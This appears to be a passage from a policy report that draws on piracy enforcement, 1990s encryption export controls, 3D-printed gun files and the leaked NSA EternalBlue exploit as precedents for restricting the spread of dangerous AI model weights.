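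Action against individual users had mixed results. Digital music sales in France rose by about 25% after a law threatened repeat offenders with penalties. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to sue pirates raised music sales by 36%, but sales returned to normal after six months because the authorities had barely enforced it. A study of warning-and-penalty laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

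All of this evidence is about consumers, most of whom would accept a legal film if piracy became a nuisance. But the most committed users kept returning to pirate sites. The 2014 data include 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. Their visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to 78, which is still more than two a day. Someone looking for an AI model to help with a serious crime is likely to be at least as persistent, and has no legal substitute.

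### Cheap legal services

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. They pointed out that a copy-protected song is worth less to a customer than an unprotected pirate copy, so stronger protection could reduce sales.

Music companies took a long time to follow this advice. In the ten years after Napster appeared, worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half. Subscription services later offered almost any song for a monthly fee and were easier to use than pirate sites. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) counted 8.4 billion visits to music piracy sites in 2025, 40% fewer than the year before and about a tenth of the visits to television piracy sites.

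Piracy as a whole remains very common. MUSO counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, down 14% from 2024. That is about 55 visits per internet user. Television accounted for 83.4 billion. Film piracy fell by 31%, partly because the Hollywood strikes of 2023 had left fewer big films to copy. Piracy of books and comics barely changed, at 65.8 billion visits. Almost three-quarters of those were for manga, Japanese comics that fans often translate long before an official version comes out.

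MUSO attributes the differences to the quality of the legal services, and the contrast between music and manga supports this. But MUSO sells anti-piracy services. It also counts visits rather than files, so one visit to a BitTorrent site may represent thousands of downloaded songs, and its figures leave out paid pirate television subscriptions.

Cheap hosted models are the AI equivalent of music subscriptions. Someone who wants help with programming or homework has little reason to look for leaked weights and rent the chips to run them, so fewer people have copies they could repost. But people whose requests are refused by hosted services still have a reason to want a private copy.

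### The liability of internet providers

Internet providers carry all file-sharing traffic, have few competitors in most places and know their customers' names. Music companies therefore tried to make them act against customers who shared files. Monitoring companies joined BitTorrent swarms, recorded the other members' IP addresses and sent notices to those members' internet providers.

Cox Communications, an American provider with millions of customers, received more than 160,000 such notices, according to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It warned some customers and suspended others, but the music companies said this was not enough and sued in 2018. A jury found Cox liable for the copying of more than 10,000 works and awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeal court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the copying, according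 to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copying only if it intended them to copy illegally. Copyright owners can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged illegal copying, as Grokster had, or designed its service for that purpose. A provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are breaking the law.

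The ruling also weakens an incentive in American copyright law. Since 1998, the law has protected online companies from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, such as cutting off repeat offenders or, for sites that store users' files, answering takedown notices. A company that is not liable does not need this protection. Two of the nine justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could check whether companies stop meeting the conditions, and could make them compulsory.

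The decision applies only to copyright. A law against distributing a dangerous AI model could impose separate duties on internet providers, but Congress would probably have to specify them, since the court was unwilling to extend liability further.

Congress is now considering blocking orders like the British ones, which would require a provider to block a specific site without making it liable for everything its customers do. Members introduced two rival bills in September 2026. Under the DEFEND IP Act, a US court would have to approve every order against a foreign piracy site, and providers could choose how to carry it out, according to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*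 (Trendacosta, 2026).

The bills differ most clearly on VPNs. Van der Sar reports in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* that the DEFEND IP Act doesn't cover VPNs, while the rival American Copyright Protection Act would let courts order VPN companies to block sites as well. In Britain, heavy users of The Pirate Bay visited VPN sites more often after the 2012 block, although the numbers were small.

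## US export rules on encryption software in the 1990s

The VPNs that let people get round site blocks depend on strong encryption, and until 2000 American companies could rarely sell strong encryption software to customers abroad. The US government restricted this software with export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The government wanted to keep the software from leaving the country, whereas record companies and film studios had tried to control copies that the public already held.

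### Why encryption counted as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted other countries to keep using codes it could break. With advice from the NSA, the State Department listed all encryption products as munitions, even simple voice scramblers for civilians.

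Civilian interest in cryptography grew after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. Two strangers can exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The NSA hoped for legal limits on such research, but an academic committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), officials soon realised they could still control which products companies sold.

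To export a munition, a company needed a licence that named the product and the actual customer. Approval took weeks or months, longer than many businesses would wait for a major computer system. Software makers also sold through dealers, who often did not know the final buyers or would not name them. For civilian goods with military uses, such as vehicles, the Commerce Department considered whether buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions law had no such provision, so officials could refuse a licence even if the customer would then buy a foreign product.

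From 1992, officials gave quick export approval to some programs with weak encryption. Under a deal with the software company RSA Data Security, programs qualified if they used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits, the same length as the keys in the DVD lock. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but a 56-bit key would have taken it 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years.

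Even weak encryption, with 40-bit keys, made interception harder for the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to filter out messages not worth recording, and it cannot do this when they are encrypted. If many people had used even weak encryption, the NSA would have had to store far more messages than it could handle.

Americans could still use strong encryption at home and send encrypted messages abroad. The controls covered the tools for encrypting and decrypting. They also covered posting a program on the internet, since foreigners could download it.

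### PGP

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email and files with public-key cryptography. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that people uploaded PGP only to US sites, but foreign users soon had it.

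The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations, and a federal grand jury in San Jose also looked into the matter. The department dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and nobody explained why. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code, the program's text as programmers write it, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the publisher, perhaps because it expected to lose a case about banning a book.

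The State Department treated printed encryption code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption programs printed in the back. The department said he could send the book anywhere but would need a licence to export a floppy disk with the same programs on it. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

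PGP's supporters used the exception for print to export the program openly. In 1997 they took printed volumes of the source code for a newer version, PGP 5.0, to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. This was slow, but the volunteers had to do it only once.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995. He had noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string of bits that can't feasibly be turned back into the input. He wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn such a function into an encryption system. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about the method, or a set of instructions in English. It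 later exempted the paper.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. By then the government had moved responsibility for regulating civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down the Commerce Department's rules too, in August 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

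In May 1999, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* agreed with her. They reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

A rule that requires a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts seldom accept. The judges found three faults with this one:

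- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and had no more specific criteria.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by passing the application to the president.
- An applicant who lost could not go to court.

The government argued that code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials power over speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought the majority was wrong to treat encryption code as a text rather than a tool. He wrote that most people who obtain the code want to run it, and only a few can read it.

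*Bernstein* is weak authority for the claim that code is speech, though supporters of free software often cite it as having established this. The majority said that much software is not expressive and gave no opinion on object code. A licensing law with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might have passed their test. More importantly, the opinion has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 when it voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the rules before that hearing could take place, and the case went back to Patel in April 2000.

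Bernstein objected to the new rules as well. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer promised not to enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to the Politech mailing list. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a serious threat of enforcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists the government as the winner.

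The ruling that still stands came from a lawsuit by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. A printed textbook chapter containing encryption code did not need one, but an electronic copy would if it contained controlled software. A trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

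In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment therefore protects source code. But they added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that a court should consider what the code does when weighing the two. They did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new rules.

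Legal scholars have criticised the reasoning in *Junger*. Orin Kerr pointed out that everything conveys information about itself. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but nobody thinks this makes the padlock speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads *Bernstein* as showing only that something can be code and still be speech. On this reading, a court still has to ask whether the government is restricting what the code expresses or what it does. The courts that banned Corley from posting DeCSS took roughly this approach. People have since argued that gun blueprints and model weights are speech too.

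Legal uncertainty helped the government. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation observed in 1994 that there was no clear line between a book about cryptography and a machine that only encrypts. As long as officials left the line vague, people with every right to publish held back for fear of breaking the law.

### The relaxation of 2000

The government loosened the rules in stages, and at first it wanted access to encrypted communications in return. In 1993 it had proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys federal agencies would hold so they could listen in if needed. Few people wanted a phone that the government could unlock, and in 1994 a researcher, Matt Blaze, showed how users could disable the access mechanism. Officials then offered easier exports to software companies that built in "key recovery", in which an outside party would keep a spare key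 for the authorities.

| Date | What companies could export without a full case-by-case review |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1997 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, with no such promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a single review |

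By 1998 the 56-bit limit was too low to satisfy customers, who had come to expect 128 bits. Longer keys needed almost no extra computing power, so buyers saw no reason to accept shorter ones.

Companies also had growing support in Congress. A bill to lift most of the controls gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. On 16 September 1999, with the bill heading for a vote, the White House announced that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau note that this preserved the administration's power to set the rules, which a new law would have reduced.

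They give several other reasons for the change. Programmers around the world were now writing open-source software together, so there was no single manufacturer to whom the government could refuse a licence. The US armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not build in good security if that meant they could not export their products. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed support from Silicon Valley.

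The rules of January 2000 kept some controls. A company had to submit a retail product for review and could ship it after thirty days if it heard nothing. Exports to countries under sanctions still needed a licence, as did many sales to foreign governments. Products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, which suited the NSA because national networks were its main targets. Anyone could post open source code online but had to notify the Commerce Department. In July 2000, after the European Union had freed its own trade in encryption, the United States dropped the licence requirement for the 15 EU members and nine other countries.

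### Did the controls fail?

By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products, in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were about as good as American ones. PGP, an encryption program, was free. A terrorist group or a hostile government could therefore get strong encryption regardless of what American companies sold, while law-abiding people had to make do with the weak versions in popular programs.

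Kehl and colleagues wrote their paper to oppose new demands for government access to encrypted phones, and they present the 1990s as a warning. Their evidence shows that determined foreigners could get strong encryption, but the number of products is weak evidence of how many people used them.

Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, but they think the controls worked for forty of their fifty years. They explain that a typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue abroad, so it needed a product it could export. It could make a stronger version for American customers, but two versions cost more and had to work with each other, and foreign customers would notice that they were getting the weaker one. Few American buyers cared enough about security to make this worthwhile, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. The export rules therefore also weakened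 the encryption that Americans used at home, which no law restricted.

In the late 1990s, 95% of connections using SSL, the system that encrypted web pages, were limited to 512-bit RSA keys, according to Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024). RSA, a public-key method, needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers do for the same protection. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit key in an ordinary cipher with a public key of about 650 bits, so a 512-bit RSA key gave less protection than a 64-bit ordinary key. People had been able to download PGP for years by then, but most used whatever encryption came with their browser.

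It is hard to tell how much of the delay the rules caused. Encryption was also difficult to build into existing systems, and was of little use to a customer until most other people had it too. Diffie and Landau wrote in August 2000, months after the US relaxed the rules, that encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different aims of control. The rules could not keep strong encryption from every foreigner, but they kept it out of most mass-market products for several years. That delay was valuable to an agency that listened to huge numbers of conversations, because its access depended on what most people used by default. A similar delay in mass-market products would be much less useful against one determined group seeking a dangerous AI model, because the group would look for a copy, as PGP's users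 did.

The economic cost of the delay is also disputed. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of them before anyone could test the forecast. Kehl and colleagues say that ending the controls helped start the internet economy. Bernstein, who fought the controls in court, doubts that online shopping needed stronger encryption to grow. Amazon's annual revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force.

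### The weak keys that stayed in use

Some of the damage appeared only in 2015. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s, programmers added "export" methods with short keys so that American software could connect to the versions sold abroad. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

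In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. The attacker sits between the browser and the website, for example by controlling a public wireless network.
2. When the browser asks for strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to ask for export encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this key although they had not asked for it.
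4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read and alter everything that passes between the two.

Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing power. Many servers used the same export key until they were restarted, so an attacker could break it once and use it against many visitors. When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates supported export keys.

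Two months later, another team published Logjam, a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It exploited a flaw in the rules that browsers and servers followed to agree on encryption, so it needed no bug in the browser. The team found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Diffie and Hellman's method relies on a large prime number, which servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

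The export rules limited key lengths so that the NSA could read foreign traffic. Fifteen years after the government lifted those limits, a criminal with $100 could exploit the same short keys against Americans. Browser makers fixed the problem by making their browsers reject short keys.

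## Blueprint files for printed guns

The munitions rules that the US State Department applied to encryption software also covered guns and the technical data for making them. In May 2013 the department used these rules against files from Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson. The files let anyone make a plastic pistol with a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects in thin layers from a digital design.

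### The takedown of 2013

Defense Distributed put the files for its single-shot pistol, the Liberator, online on 5 May. Three days later the State Department told Wilson to remove them, along with nine other files for gun parts, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. As with encryption programs, posting the files online counted as an export. Wilson took the files down, but by his group's count people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days.

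"I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science (2013). Many of the downloads had gone through Mega, a storage service in New Zealand. After the takedown, Drew Prindle of Digital Trends found well over 2,000 computers offering the complete file through The Pirate Bay.

Far fewer people seem to have made the gun. Motherboard reported at the time that there was no sign of anyone printing it, and California police records fit that report. The California Attorney General's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) reports that police in the state recovered four "ghost guns" in 2013 and 13 in 2014. These are guns without serial numbers that unlicensed people make or assemble, whether from printed parts or from kits. Many home-made guns never reach the police, but if even a tenth of the downloaders had printed a pistol, police would probably have recovered more.

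### The lawsuits over the files

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued the State Department. Like Bernstein in his case about encryption code, they argued that the government could not require a licence before publication. A trial judge refused to suspend the requirement while the case continued, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the court wrongly kept the files offline, Defense Distributed could still publish them later, but if it wrongly allowed publication, copies would stay online for good. It did not decide whether the files were speech.

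The government settled in June 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files. The company planned to release them on 1 August. Several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government's decision to allow publication. In 2019 he ruled that decision unlawful, partly because officials had not given adequate reasons for it.

The government then moved the export rules for most civilian guns to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence to post files that a printer can use directly to make a gun's main part. In 2020 another federal judge in Seattle blocked the move for gun files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

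Export rules do not stop one American from giving a file to another, so some states passed their own laws. New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a warning letter in July 2018. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, recounts what followed. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a licensed gun manufacturer, a file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company has published online again since 2020, but it screens out people abroad and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The state could change what a known company did, but it had no similar power over the unknown people who had kept copies since 2013.

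Defense Distributed and the foundation challenged the New Jersey law as a restriction on speech. After courts in Texas and New Jersey had argued for years over which of them should hear the case, the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against the challengers on 12 February 2026. Krause, writing for all three judges, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code. To tell the difference, a court has to consider:

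- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what ideas, if any, it communicates

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison in *Junger* between code and a musical score. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, but a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She considered code more like air navigation charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they contain information. She added that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression.

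The Third Circuit's February decision left New Jersey's law in force, but the court did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether the state may restrict them if they are. It dismissed the case because the challengers had not explained which of their files could program a printer or what ideas those files conveyed. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add this information, and they had declined. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) describes the decision as upholding the law, but the ruling was narrower than that.

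The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and in August the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Their petition (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026) argues that appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something has First Amendment protection without further proof that it is expressive.

Under Krause's test, model weights would probably have a weaker claim to protection as speech than gun files. A person can open a gun design on a screen, examine it and learn how the parts fit together. Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer cannot read the meaning of a model's weights, which mainly serve as instructions for a machine. He allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest AI regulation. Even then, he thinks the government could restrict distribution if it had an important reason unrelated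 to the message and went no further than necessary.

### Rules on kits and unfinished parts

Most states concerned about ghost guns have focused on more than the files. Seventeen states regulate or ban printed guns themselves, according to *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. California also lets officials sue people who distribute gun-making code. In February 2026 its attorney general sued two companies and more than 100 individuals, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *California Sues Companies for Supporting Ghost Gun Manufacturing*.

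For years, though, buying a kit was an easier way to get an untraceable gun. Companies sold sets of nearly finished parts without serial numbers or background checks, on the theory that an unfinished gun did not count as a gun. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule that treated many kits and unfinished parts as firearms. It required their sellers to have a licence, put serial numbers on the main parts and run background checks on buyers.

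The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the majority asked only whether it could lawfully apply to some products. The majority held that it could, because buyers could quickly turn some kits into working guns. The justices left harder cases for later and did not consider whether a design file might count as a gun part.

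California went further in 2022 and 2023, passing laws that generally ban the sale of unfinished gun parts and the possession of guns without serial numbers. Data on the guns police recover in the state are the best available evidence of what changed.

| Year | Ghost guns recovered in California | Guns with serial numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 695 | 43,141 |
| 2019 | 1,593 | 42,822 |
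| 2020 | 5,579 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 46,288 |

From July 2018, California required people who made guns at home to apply for a serial number. Police recoveries of guns without serial numbers still rose almost sixteenfold in three years, so this requirement did little by itself. After the state and federal governments began targeting sellers of kits and parts, these recoveries fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025. Recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2%, so a general drop in gun crime or police activity is unlikely to explain the decline.

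The figures cannot show how much of the fall came from any one measure. California was also suing kit companies, and some cities passed their own rules. The full effect may be larger than 37%, because guns often reach the police years after someone acquires them. The median gap between sale and recovery was 2.3 years for guns that California could trace to a dealer, and the delay may be similar for kits bought before the bans.

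The national figures stop too early to test the federal rule properly. The Justice Department reported that police recovered 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. According to ATF analysis quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, part of that rise came from police getting better at identifying such guns. The agency's totals imply about 27,230 recoveries in 2022, so the increase had almost stopped by 2023, the first full year of the rule.

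None of these figures separates printed guns from kit guns. Fortune (2026) notes that the federal report gave no number for printed guns, although police believe a printed gun killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. In 2025, California officers recorded 6,522 of the 8,877 guns without serial numbers only as "Privately Made Firearm".

People may therefore have turned to printers as kits became harder to buy. The gun-control group Moms Demand Action, in *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), says police in California are finding more printed guns. But police recovered about 4,000 fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021. Even if every ghost gun recovered in 2025 was printed, printing had not made up for the loss of kits, at least among the guns that police found.

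### Printers that refuse a design

Lawmakers worried about this switch want printers to detect gun designs and block them from being printed. In May 2026, New York became the first state to enact such a requirement. Washington and California considered similar bills. The original Californian bill would have banned the sale of any printer not on a state list, according to Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026).

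A printer with blocking technology would handle a job roughly as follows:

1. The user makes or downloads a three-dimensional design.
2. A program called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and works out how the printer has to move to make each one.
3. Before printing starts, a detection program compares the design with a library of known gun parts.
4. If the design is too similar to one of them, the printer refuses the job.

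The detection program could run in the slicer, in the printer or on a company's server. It cannot just compare hashes, as BitTorrent does, because a slightly altered design would get past it. It has to measure how similar two shapes are, and someone has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

A strict setting catches more altered gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the program blocks 95% of gun parts and 1% of everything else. Out of ten million jobs, it would block 95 of the 100 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects, so only about one block in a thousand would be correct. If the program blocked only 0.01% of harmless objects, it would still make about ten wrong blocks for every correct one.

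Critics doubt that a program could come close to those rates. Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that gun parts often have the same shapes as ordinary parts. He gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. If the software lets drills through, designers can make gun parts look more like drills. *California* (2026), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), cites printing professionals who say the technology does not exist and cannot be built.

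Both state laws allow for the possibility that the critics are right. New York's requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if its expert group finds that blocking is not yet feasible. California weakened its bill in August 2026, as Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* describes, and the governor signed it on 26 September. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the law's requirements depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards.

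From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department gets up to 24 months to write its own requirements, and a ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins a year later. If the department finds a standard at a first check in July 2027 and uses all 24 months, the ban will start in July 2030. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never start.

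Owners could also remove the detection software, because many printers run on open-source programs that anyone can modify and reinstall. Blocking has the same weakness as copy protection on a personal computer, since the customer controls the machine in both cases. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier draft that would have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The final law has no such offence, and it lets people keep and use printers they already own.

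Blocking could still have some effect even if it didn't stop skilled users. In the 1990s most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and most printer owners may keep the software that came with their machine. A teenager who wants a gun on impulse might give up if the printer blocked the file, while an organised seller would find a way round it. There is no evidence yet on how many people would give up and how many would get round the block, because no state has put a blocking requirement into effect.

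Many colour photocopiers have long blocked the copying of banknotes, which is an encouraging precedent for blocking printed guns, though guns are much harder to detect. Central banks print a special pattern on many genuine notes that the machines detect, and leaving it out makes a forgery worse. A gun works equally well without any such mark, so a printer has to recognise it by shape alone.

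## Hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency

Unlike Defense Distributed, which wanted everyone to have its gun files, the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep its hacking tools to itself. It kept one of them, EternalBlue, secret for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and within eleven weeks attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history.

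### What secrecy gained

EternalBlue is an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It used a flaw in the network file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows to let the NSA break into computers running some versions of the system. One former NSA employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

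The tool would work only until Microsoft learned of the flaw and fixed it. Some officials discussed telling the company, because anyone else who found the flaw could use it against Americans. One of the former employees said that if a target noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable. While the NSA kept quiet, the military and many other institutions replaced some of their most vulnerable software.

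The US government does report most of the flaws it finds. Thomas Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, put the share at almost 90% in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), and said the government kept the rest for national security. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing everything would amount to "unilateral disarmament". But the share reported doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is, and one flaw in a program as common as Windows can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

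Other spies may have had some of the NSA's tools before the leak. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group that was using a version of another of the leaked tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic recorded during an attack.

If so, the NSA risked giving its tools away each time it used them. Users of a hosted AI model receive only its answers, so the owner does not risk giving away the weights each time someone uses it.

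### How the tools got out

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools and offer to sell the rest | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue uses | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

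Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files, allegedly including almost all of the agency's hacking tools. He later received a nine-year prison sentence, but prosecutors never showed that the Shadow Brokers' copies came from him, and the group kept posting messages while he was in custody.

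Even if the FBI had caught all of the Shadow Brokers, it could not have recovered the tools after April 2017, because anyone could download them and the government had no list of the people who did. The group had also published working exploits, not just a description of the flaws. Turning a description into a tool takes time and talent, but even a novice could use the finished exploits.

In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. But a thief can fire a missile only once, whereas North Korea, Russia and any criminal who found a copy could all use EternalBlue.

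### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and displays a demand for money to unlock them. Its makers combined EternalBlue with code that spread the ransomware between computers without anyone opening a file. The US government blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Paying did not unlock the files, so Bossert concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to cause havoc.

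The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) estimates that WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while Fortune (2017) gives an estimate of more than 300,000 in 150 countries. The losses are less certain. Johnson's *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) quotes a security company's estimate of over $1 billion in the first four days, and The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) gives a total of about $4 billion. Both are rough guesses, since most victims never published their costs.

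The best records come from England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them, and the other 46 had disruptions such as precautionary email shutdowns. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, a "broad estimate", according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*.

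### NotPetya

NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but its makers had not kept the codes needed to unlock the files. The attackers hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for tax returns, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. A hospital network in Pennsylvania could not use its most important systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

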